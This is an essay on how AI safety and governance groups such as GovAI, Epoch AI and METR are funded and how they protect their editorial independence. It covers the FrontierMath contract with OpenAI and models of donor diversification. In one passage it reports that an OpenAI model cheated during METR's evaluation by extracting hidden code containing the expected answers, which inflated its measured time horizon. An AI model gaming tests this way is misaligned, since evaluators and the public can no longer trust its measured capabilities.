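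The cap mainly protects FAR.AI's financial independence. An organisation that loses a tenth of its revenue has to make cuts but will probably survive. If GovAI adopted the same cap and its revenue matched its 2025 spending, it could take about $1.2 million a year from AI developers, enough to pay for three or four staff.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) refuses "primary funding" from governments and corporations but does not define "primary". It lists Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body, as a supporter of one of its programmes, so the policy seems to allow governments to support individual programmes. Companies could presumably do the same. CFG's seed funding covers its baseline costs for five years, so a company that withdrew its support during that time could end a programme but could not easily close the organisation.

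Some of CFG's money comes through hosts of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners recommend where the money goes. Outsiders see only the host unless the recipient names the owner, as CFG does for one climate fund. When the owner isn't named, they can't easily check whether a ban on company money is being followed.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Intellectual Independence Policy* allows money from a broad range of sources, but only from donors who do not seek to influence its research or recommendations. The institute keeps control of sponsored projects and publishes its donors, audited accounts and tax returns. The policy would exclude a donor who demanded changes to a draft, but not one who asked for nothing and influenced the research only because staff hoped to win its next grant.

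Epoch AI accepts contracts from AI companies. It publishes a list of clients and projects, though it may omit contracts worth less than $30,000. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and it looks for projects that offer editorial independence and public results. It tightened its disclosure rules because a contract with OpenAI went badly wrong.

### The FrontierMath contract

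FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, and the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a planned set of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

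Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, and received permission shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI used the benchmark to promote the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives o3's score as 25.2 percent, against 2 percent for the best earlier model. The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, published on the day of the presentation, thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

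The rest came out in January 2025 in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and many did not know that OpenAI was involved. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email each other about the problems. These precautions made it natural to assume that no AI company would see the problems.

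Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder over the contract, which had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told only some of them. The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI, but not why many contributors did not know that any company was involved.

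Critics also questioned o3's score. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, Meyer (2025) reports that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus used those words to describe OpenAI's presentation of the model. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used them to guide o3's development at all. When a reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing, one of the mathematicians replied that nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept to it.

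A company can also gain from a benchmark without training on it. If it can run the test at will, it can try many small versions of a model and develop the ones that score best. Some of the mathematicians were worried about AI risk, and their work might have helped OpenAI build more capable models. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, doubted the advantage was large, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself without much delay.

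The 50 withheld solutions should have helped settle the argument. Besiroglu's apology suggested that this set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that it was still in development. The mathematician personally believed o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch AI changed a result to please it. The clearest harm was to the contributors, who had agreed to the work without being told that OpenAI was sponsoring it. One of them wrote that, "reading between the lines", it had been clear from the beginning that there was an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. This mathematician drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and was later glad to have stayed. Others might have left if Epoch AI had told them plainly who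 the sponsor was.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they took part, and to publish both. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* carries a standing notice that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also changed the ownership arrangement for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark and sells anyone access to the programs that check solutions. The same page discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

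OpenAI remained a customer of Epoch AI, whose listed 2026 contracts with the company include an audit of FrontierMath's data. Disclosing the contract lets readers ask about it but does not remove every conflict of interest. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42 percent. If the audit contributed to those corrections, OpenAI helped pay to fix a test used to evaluate its own models. The company could benefit if some errors were found and others were not, although a more accurate test also helps everyone who relies on the scores.

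OpenAI paid for commissioned work, so a ban like GovAI's on donations would not have stopped the payment, but a cap like FAR.AI's might have. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch AI $4.1 million in April 2024, and on that income alone a 10 percent cap would have allowed about $460,000 from companies. A LessWrong reader used job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. But the estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, so the cost of 300 may have been near or below the cap.

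| Organisation | Rule on company money | Would the rule have stopped the FrontierMath contract? |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | No donations "currently" | No, because the money was not a donation |
| IAPS | No funding | Yes |
| AI Now | No corporate donors | Unclear, because a client may not count as a donor |
| FAR.AI | At most 10% of revenue from AI developers | Only if the payment exceeded the cap, but the paper would have had to acknowledge it |
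| CFG | No "primary" corporate funding | Probably not |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Only donors who do not seek influence | Probably not, but it publishes its funders |
| Epoch AI, since 2025 | Contracts with editorial independence and disclosure | No, but contributors would have known from the start |

For most of these organisations, prompt disclosure would have prevented more of the damage than the limit on company money. Some LessWrong readers drew the same lesson. One saw no problem with a safety organisation taking an AI company's money as long as it did not deny doing so, and tended to agree that these organisations should not sign agreements that hide their partners. But another argued that good intentions only change how long people take to give in to incentives.

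### What a ban on donations leaves out

Companies can help a think tank, or gain influence over it, in many ways without donating. GovAI, for example, works closely with the companies whose money it refuses.

GovAI's rule against donations from for-profit companies would allow it to charge them for advice, though it does not report doing so. In 2025, its researchers gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out what level of risk it will not accept and how it will stay below that level. GovAI hopes to improve this advice considerably by expanding its teams on risk management and threats. Changing "donations" back to "funding" in the rule would prohibit fees for this advice.

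If GovAI gives free advice on a safety framework to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, its donors are paying for expertise the company could easily afford. FAR.AI and Epoch AI charge companies partly to avoid subsidizing them in this way. Free advice may still be a good use of charitable money, because a better safety framework could protect millions of people who are not the company's customers.

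The threat to independence comes from access, because a company can stop consulting researchers who criticise it, and a think tank that values its influence on safety frameworks may soften a paper to keep that influence. GovAI has continued to publish criticism. In 2024 it designed a rubric for assessing companies' frameworks, and in 2025 its researchers raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its protections because a competitor has released a risky model. Publishing a low grade for a company while advising it would be a harder test of GovAI's independence.

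Bias would be difficult to see in much of GovAI's work. Markus Anderljung, one of its leaders, said in 2021 that GovAI had seldom taken a position in its policy papers on whether there should be more or less regulation. Such papers can still favour a company by leaving out some policy options.

AI companies sometimes give researchers free credits to use their models. The credits have a market price, so on a strict reading they are a donation, but they may never appear in a list of donors. GovAI's policy does not mention credits, and there is no public sign that it has taken any. Most of its work probably needs little computing. An organisation that tests many models would find credits harder to refuse because its computing costs are higher. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 just for its computing budget.

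GovAI accepts donations from individuals, including through Every.org and Giving What We Can, and its ban on company money does not exclude people who work at AI companies. A company's co-founder who gives $5 million a year might have power over GovAI, unlike an engineer who gives $500.

Donation matching makes it even harder to separate company money from employees' own gifts. Under the terms Anthropic offered its early employees, the company would add $30,000 to a $10,000 gift, so three quarters of the total would be company money. GovAI's policy does not make clear whether GovAI would accept the $30,000. Refusing gifts from everyone who works at an AI company would be excessive, but a think tank could publish the employer of anyone who gives more than a set amount.

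GovAI's ban depends on the donor's legal form. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit, so GovAI could accept its money even though the foundation holds shares in OpenAI and controls it. The ban would probably exclude Anthropic's planned public benefit fund, which will be a limited liability company. The two donors have similar interests in how governments regulate AI.

The gap already matters for GovAI because its main funders have included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, which all have links to Anthropic's 2021 investment round. FAR.AI's cap covers more because it includes charities acting on behalf of AI developers. However, a foundation that controls a developer might argue that the developer acts on the foundation's behalf, not the other way round.

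Several of GovAI's 2025 fellows now work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a research scholar moved to Microsoft. A researcher who hopes for such a job has a personal reason to avoid offending a future employer. This may be a stronger incentive than a modest donation to GovAI would create, because the researcher would receive the whole salary.

GovAI's rules on recusal cover part of this problem. People with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the decision, and those with a strong conflict must not offer opinions on it. These rules work for someone who already has a job at DeepMind, but a researcher who hopes to apply there next year may not seem to have a conflict. GovAI could ask researchers to declare job applications to companies they are writing about.

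A ban on donations also does not restrict who pays a think tank's outside collaborators. In 2021 Anderljung expected most people who worked with GovAI to be paid by someone else. In November 2026 GovAI listed 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows. Four of them, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Another, Michael Aird, directed the AI programme at Longview, one of GovAI's funders. Affiliates do not run GovAI, and none of its four directors was listed as working for an AI company.

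Ties to a company do not always produce loyalty to it. Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. People who move between think tanks and companies can also improve safety if they take what they have learned with them. GovAI's fellowships exist partly to supply companies and governments with people who understand AI policy.

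### Why a ban may still be worth having

A ban with gaps can still be useful. If an AI company supplied a fifth of GovAI's income, the director would have a reason to worry about that company's reaction before every paper on regulation. Refusing the money removes one way for the company to apply pressure. The ban also spares the director from having to decide whether to accept a large gift when the think tank is short of cash.

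One donation from a for-profit company would show that GovAI had broken its rule against taking such money, whereas outsiders can hardly disprove a claim that a donor had no influence. Proving that an organisation has kept the rule is harder. American public charities report their large donors to the tax authority, but the public version of the return usually leaves out the names, so outsiders mostly have to trust the charity's own list unless a donor or an employee contradicts it.

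The main argument against a ban on company money is that someone else has to pay. Open Philanthropy's grant records list two grants to GovAI in February 2025, totaling $3.4 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a third, of $2.8 million. Together, the three grants equal about 52 percent of what GovAI spent that year. This is a rough measure of dependence, since the grants may cover several years and the total leaves out further support from May 2025. But it is strong evidence that GovAI could not easily replace its main funder while refusing money from every company.

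A small share of company money would reduce that dependence only slightly. Suppose a think tank gets 70 percent of its income from one philanthropist, 20 percent from a second and 10 percent from a third. If it keeps all its existing grants and accepts company money up to FAR.AI's cap of 10 percent, the main funder's share falls to 63 percent and the effective number of funders rises from 1.9 to 2.2. To bring the main funder down to 50 percent, the think tank would have to get about 29 percent of its income from companies, nearly three times the cap, and it would then also depend seriously on the industry it studies.

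Refusing company money does more harm when philanthropists decline to fund a project. Epoch AI asked several possible funders to pay for its mathematics benchmark before it turned to OpenAI, and without OpenAI's money the benchmark might have been smaller or not existed at all. A contract with a company can also give researchers information that a grant cannot, for example through early access to a model. These benefits are greater for an organisation that measures AI systems than for one that recommends laws, so Epoch AI and GovAI can reasonably choose different rules on company money.

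A think tank that advises governments on regulating frontier AI companies probably gains more than it loses by refusing those companies' money. The case for refusing all for-profit money is weaker. GovAI's rule excludes insurers and law firms as well as OpenAI, even though an insurer that expects to pay for AI accidents might want strict safety rules.

A narrower ban could cover only companies that develop frontier models, along with their largest investors and suppliers. It would allow funding from other companies, but someone would have to decide which companies the ban covered. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft both invests in AI companies and builds its own models, and an insurer's pension fund may hold shares in both. GovAI's broader rule avoids these arguments, but it also excludes some donors with little stake in GovAI's conclusions.

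## Widening the sources of income

A think tank that refuses company money can still depend less on its main philanthropist by finding other donors, taking government money or building up savings. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to do this, and METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, has attracted an unusually varied set of donors. But extra donors do little to protect a think tank's independence if they share the main funder's advisers, beliefs or investments. METR also needs access to AI companies' models, which donors cannot provide.

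### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

Open Philanthropy published its appeal for more funders in October 2025. It pointed to work that Good Ventures did not want to fund, and explained that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source. Policy groups had a further reason to seek other donors, because a donor's identity affects how much influence their work has. For example, it helps a right-of-centre group to have recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy to have recognisably European ones.

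CFG has donors of the second kind. Much of its seed money came from the Dreamery Foundation, which has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at the European level. This protects CFG from the suspicion that it speaks for American donors, although a Eurosceptic politician may not consider the foundation any more neutral than they are.

A suitable donor can improve a group's reputation without making the group more independent. If Coefficient Giving's staff find a project and a conservative donor pays for it on their advice, the project gains a new funder, but the same people have judged whether it deserves money. Open Philanthropy typically advised policy donors in this way instead of running pooled funds, although the donors turned down most of its suggestions.

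The most persuasive part of the appeal was the admission that Open Philanthropy had been slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was "now playing catch-up". The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that research. A second funder that simply followed Open Philanthropy's advice would have been just as late.

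### The arithmetic of a ceiling

Suppose a think tank decides that one funder may supply at most a share s of its income. If its other income is O, the funder's largest permitted grant G must satisfy G = s(G + O), which rearranges to:

G = O × s / (1 − s)

The table shows this calculation for three ceilings. The last column applies them to GovAI, assuming its 2025 income equalled the $11.9 million it spent.

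| Ceiling on one funder | What each outside dollar unlocks | Outside money GovAI would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | $1.00 | $5.95 million |
| One third | $0.50 | $7.9 million |
| One fifth (GiveWell's rule) | $0.25 | $9.5 million |

If the main funder caps its share of a grantee's funding at half, each dollar from an outside donor allows it to give another dollar if it wants to. Open Philanthropy called this an implicit match, and occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also runs a matching programme, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

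The match also works in reverse. A think tank with a ceiling of one half might raise $3 million from outside donors and take $3 million from its main funder. If an outside donor who gave $1 million leaves, the think tank can accept only $2 million from the main funder, so its income falls from $6 million to $4 million. Without the ceiling, it would fall to $5 million. In general, with a ceiling of s, each outside dollar lost costs the think tank 1/(1 − s) dollars, which is $1.50 at a ceiling of one third and $1.25 at one fifth.

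An outside donor therefore has more power over the organisation than the size of its gift suggests. The board could reduce this power by averaging income over three years, or by suspending the ceiling in an emergency. But a main funder's share tends to jump in emergencies, as it probably did for many grantees after FTX collapsed.

The implicit match may account for part of Open Philanthropy's estimate that it could offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Suppose a dollar given to a think tank does v times as much good as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. An outside dollar does v directly and also moves one Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth v, for a total gain of v + (v − 1), or 2v − 1. A think tank only 1.5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant would then offer an outside donor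 a return of 2, and one 3 times as good would offer a return of 5. If v is 1, the match adds nothing, because the Good Ventures dollar would have done as much good elsewhere.

A ceiling on one funder's share of income is practical for an organisation already close to it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center for AI Safety received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, so a ceiling of one half would hardly have constrained it. Epoch AI would have lost most of its donations under the same ceiling. Its other listed donors have given about $2.2 million since 2022, so Coefficient Giving could have given no more than that, instead of $47.8 million. Contract income would have raised this limit by an unknown amount.

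Meeting the ceiling also doesn't guarantee variety. A think tank that gets half its income from each of two funders stays within a ceiling of one half, but its effective number of funders is only 2.

### Where other money could come from

Other longtermist funds are the easiest donors for an AI governance group to approach, because they already understand the work. Their grants are usually much smaller than Coefficient Giving's. In October 2026 Epoch AI received $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving. To meet GiveWell's rule with grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average size, about $390,000, GovAI would need 24 a year. Longview's expected $350 million for AI safety in 2026 would make it a serious alternative for a few large grantees.

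Older foundations can give on a larger scale. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from a funding initiative at TED, the non-profit known for its talks. The initiative's donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. METR's money was part of $38 million for a joint project with RAND that METR described as monitoring AI systems for dangerous capabilities. A governance think tank may find this route harder, because a testing project is probably easier to explain to a general foundation than a paper on AI developers' liability.

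Governments have large budgets and no stake in longtermism, but their money is not always separate from longtermist funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that a $10.9 million AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy. A researcher with one of these grants could truthfully name a public funder even though some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, on which the rest of the field already depends. A governance think tank also has to consider whether it could criticise a ministry that pays its salaries.

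Paid work brings in clients who have their own uses for the research. Epoch AI lists 17 engagements with 13 clients, including the hedge fund Bridgewater and an electricity research institute. Nearly half of the engagements (eight) were for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Anthropic, whose models Epoch AI measures. If the average engagement paid $100,000, the total would be $1.7 million, which is small compared with $50 million in donations. METR is also a client, so some of Epoch AI's earnings may have originally come from philanthropy.

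Evaluators disagree about whether to charge the companies they test. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair payment, as in larger and better-established industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the companies whose accounts they check. Fees would make an evaluator less dependent on philanthropy, but a paying company could switch to a more lenient evaluator.

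Small donors are the least able to put pressure on an organisation, because losing any one of them hardly matters. METR takes small gifts through the donation site Every.org, which passes them on in batches without restrictions. METR would have needed more than 82,000 gifts of $100 to cover the $8.2 million it spent in 2024.

An organisation can also protect itself with savings, even if they came from its main funder. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* summarises METR's 2024 tax filing, which showed year-end net assets of $5.4 million, or about eight months' spending. With that much saved, METR could lose a large donor and still have time to look for another before cutting staff. A full year's reserve would have required another $2.8 million.

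Savings helped Redwood Research keep working through 2024, when its accounts showed almost no new money. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. It still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for more than two years at that rate, and in November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million. The fall in revenue may partly reflect accounting, because American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it.

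### How METR pays for its work

METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR has since found most of its named donors elsewhere. On its website, METR thanks the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others. It does not name Coefficient Giving.

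Some longtermist money remains, as METR also thanks Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt both invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR does not publish the size of each gift, so outsiders can't calculate an effective number of donors. The Audacious Project may have supplied most of the money at first, since its $17 million exceeded METR's 2024 income of $13.6 million and equalled about two years of spending.

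METR accepts no funding from AI companies, and *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that this includes payment for its evaluations. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. However, the companies give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning credits for using their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, which makes them more useful to it than free access for evaluations alone. METR does not publish what the credits would have cost.

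METR has tightened its rule on gifts from AI company staff. In an earlier fundraising post, Elizabeth Barnes, who has led METR, said it was open to donations from individual AI lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The stricter rule removes a clear conflict of interest, but it also excludes many of the people whom Anthropic's listing has made rich. The wording leaves unclear whether METR can accept money from a pooled fund to which an employee has given, if the fund's own staff decide to support METR.

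The rule may also slow METR's growth, because METR competes for staff with the companies it studies. Barnes said the main constraint on METR's work was hiring researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limited recruitment as AI companies kept raising pay. Salaries were about half of METR's spending in 2024. A think tank that hires policy analysts has less of this problem, since fewer analysts could get an engineer's salary at OpenAI.

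### Access to companies' models

METR does not depend on AI companies' money, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased American models. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early METR statement, called for outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access. METR still lacked this security when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the finished model, another version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

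METR (2026) explained these terms in a footnote to the report. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a donor had this power over a think tank's papers, the think tank would lack editorial independence by almost any definition.

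The same report shows how much can depend on an evaluator's judgement. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours when METR counted it as success.

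METR published both numbers and called neither robust. It then concluded, partly from test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Because METR published every version of the estimate, readers could judge its choice for themselves, but they could not check OpenAI's scores.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR acknowledged in the report that its relationships with the companies had affected some judgement calls. It objected to relatively few of the redactions they requested, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator could reasonably have left out weak claims anyway. Still, this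 is more direct evidence of outside influence on published work than critics have produced about longtermist donors.

More donors would not stop a company from shutting out an evaluator that had criticised it. Only a law or a binding agreement could do that. But varied funding does let METR survive a company's refusal to cooperate, whereas an evaluator that depended on the company's fees would lose its income along with its access.

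### More donors and more independent donors

Suppose n donors each give a think tank the same amount on average. Each gift varies from year to year with variance σ², a measure of how far it tends to swing from its average. The correlation between any two gifts is ρ, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall in step. Averaging the gifts means adding n variances and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs of donors, each equal to ρσ², and dividing by n². The result is:

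variance of average income = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

With five donors and a correlation of 0.8, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, so the variance is only 16 percent lower than with one donor. The next table gives the reduction in other cases:

| Number of equal donors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 20 | 95% | 48% | 19% |

If donors' contributions have a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of donors could not reduce the variance in income by more than 20 percent, while just two unrelated donors would reduce it far more.

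Real donors give unequal amounts. If their gifts vary by similar proportions, the same formula works with the concentration index (HHI) in place of 1/n. A think tank whose three donors supply 70, 20 and 10 percent of its income has an index of 0.54. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of its income is 9 percent lower than with a single donor. With equal shares, the reduction would be 13 percent. With the original shares but a correlation of 0.2, it would be 37 percent. A director with time to approach one new donor should therefore usually prefer a donor from outside the field to another fund with similar views to the first.

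Nobody appears to have measured these correlations among AI safety donors, and 0.8 is only an illustration. But they can be high, as in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's assets shrank and FTX collapsed.

Whether donors cut their funding at the same time also depends on what goes wrong. A crash in AI shares could hurt Tallinn, Schmidt and the OpenAI Foundation together, although they want different things from AI policy. A strong argument that AI is less dangerous than longtermists think might lead Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give less, but would hardly affect a foundation that funds AI research out of a general interest in public policy. Donors who share an adviser can also stop giving at the same time if the adviser changes its mind, even if their money comes from unrelated businesses.

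The main danger to editorial independence is that several donors might object to the same paper. Suppose a think tank has five donors who give equal amounts, and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving over the paper. If they decide separately, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. If they all follow the same adviser, it is one in ten. The expected loss is 10 percent of income in both cases, but only in the second would the director have good reason to fear that publishing could close the think tank.

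### Whether diversification helps non-profits

Researchers have studied for decades whether varied income improves the financial health of other kinds of non-profit, without reaching a clear answer. In 2019, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They explain its lessons for managers in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*. Varied income was associated with better financial health in some studies, worse in others, and no difference in the rest. The studies disagreed partly because they measured different outcomes, from income growth to survival, in different kinds of organisation.

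The later paper *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covers 11,335 American organisations from 2003 to 2020 and finds that diversification harmed their finances. Emergency charities may be a special case, because a disaster can raise their costs and change their income at the same time.

Researchers have also studied whether varied income is steadier. Portfolio theory, which economists developed for investors, suggests that spreading money across sources lowers risk but also lowers expected return. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (Mayer, Wang and colleagues, 2014) found that non-profits should not assume this trade-off applies to them. Choi, in research at the University of Georgia, found that diversification made income steadier in normal times but helped less during recessions. The correlation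 formula predicts this pattern if donors who usually act separately all cut back in a crisis.

These findings apply only loosely to AI governance, because the studies usually count kinds of income, such as donations, government contracts and sales, rather than donors. By that measure, METR had almost no diversification in 2024, when contributions made up 99.7 percent of its income, however varied its donors were. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences* reports that the main kind of income predicted non-profits' profitability better than the number of kinds did. It also warns that too much variety can raise costs and complicate operations.

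A think tank with one generous donor could be financially healthy but lack intellectual freedom, avoiding every subject the donor dislikes. Hung and Hager count autonomy among the benefits of varied income, but they leave open whether depending on many funders is better than depending on one. They also list visibility as a benefit, since donors and clients may become an organisation's allies. For a policy group, gaining allies could matter as much as the money.

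### What it costs to have more donors

Every new donor takes up staff time, because someone has to find the donor, write the application, answer questions and report on the results. If each donor took two weeks of a director's year, five donors would take ten weeks and 15 would take 30. A large think tank can hire a fundraiser, but a group of six people may have to give up a research project.

Donors can also want incompatible things. A right-of-centre foundation might pay a think tank to work on competition with China, while a European donor pays it to promote international agreements. The researchers could do both honestly, but each donor may object to the other's name on the website. General support would not remove this conflict, because the conflict is about the organisation's reputation, not how it spends a particular grant.

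New donors sometimes drive away old ones. Hung and Hager call this crowd-out, and give the example of people who stop donating to an agency because it has government contracts. In a reply to Barnes's fundraising post, a reader who admired METR argued that individual effective altruists should probably give elsewhere, since the Audacious Project grant suggested that METR could raise money outside the movement. A charity that seeks new donors to become more independent can thus lose some of its oldest supporters. Limiting the main funder to half of the charity's income has the opposite effect, since each new outside dollar lets that funder give more.

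### Pooled funds and shared decisions

A pooled fund collects money from several donors and makes one decision about each applicant. This saves everyone time and protects the fund if any one donor leaves. It protects grantees much less, because they still have to convince a single team. A think tank that got half its income from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund would be in financial trouble if the fund's team lost interest.

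The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the reverse arrangement. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which 12 people evaluated grants for a single donor, Tallinn. Six worked on the main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. An applicant whom one evaluator dislikes can still win over another, which helps to offset each evaluator's blind spots. But all 12 depended on a single fortune, as the Future Fund's regrantors had.

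Some applicants badly need a second funder to assess their work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and did not get it. The founder later wrote that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving may have been right about the project, but the project's founder evidently saw no realistic alternative.

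*Lightcone Commons*, the guide to the platform Habryka announced in 2026, describes a way to combine several funders with several evaluators. Each funder and evaluator ranks applicants in the order they would ideally fund them. When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3 percent, with discounts for large funders.

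Suppose a think tank needs $600,000, and three funders with $10 million, $4 million and $1 million to give away all rank it first. They would pay $400,000, $160,000 and $40,000. The largest funder supplies two thirds of the grant, so the effective number of funders is only 1.9. But if that funder drops the think tank before the round, the other two automatically pay $480,000 and $120,000, and the think tank loses nothing. If it had applied to each funder separately, its director would have had to discover the gap and persuade somebody to fill it.

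This protection works only if the remaining funders rank the project highly and have enough money. In the example, they have $5 million between them, so a grantee that needed $8 million could not survive the loss of the largest funder, even if the others ranked it highly.

Cost-sharing also gives funders a reason to misstate their preferences. The $4 million funder could rank the think tank lower than it deserves, hope that the largest funder pays, and spend the $160,000 on something else. If every funder did this, a project they all wanted might get nothing. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz credits participants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, which he had joined four times, with cooperating to shut out anyone who games the system. He writes that participants in the new platform will need to keep doing so. Mowshowitz is an evaluator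 for its first round, which the organisers expect to distribute about $20 million.

This kind of trust is easier to maintain among people who know each other, and the first round relies on such people. Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied some of the initial money, and at least one evaluator comes from Tallinn's existing fund. The platform could make grantees more independent if it attracts large donors from outside this circle. Their money would not depend on AI shares, and they might rank the applicants differently.
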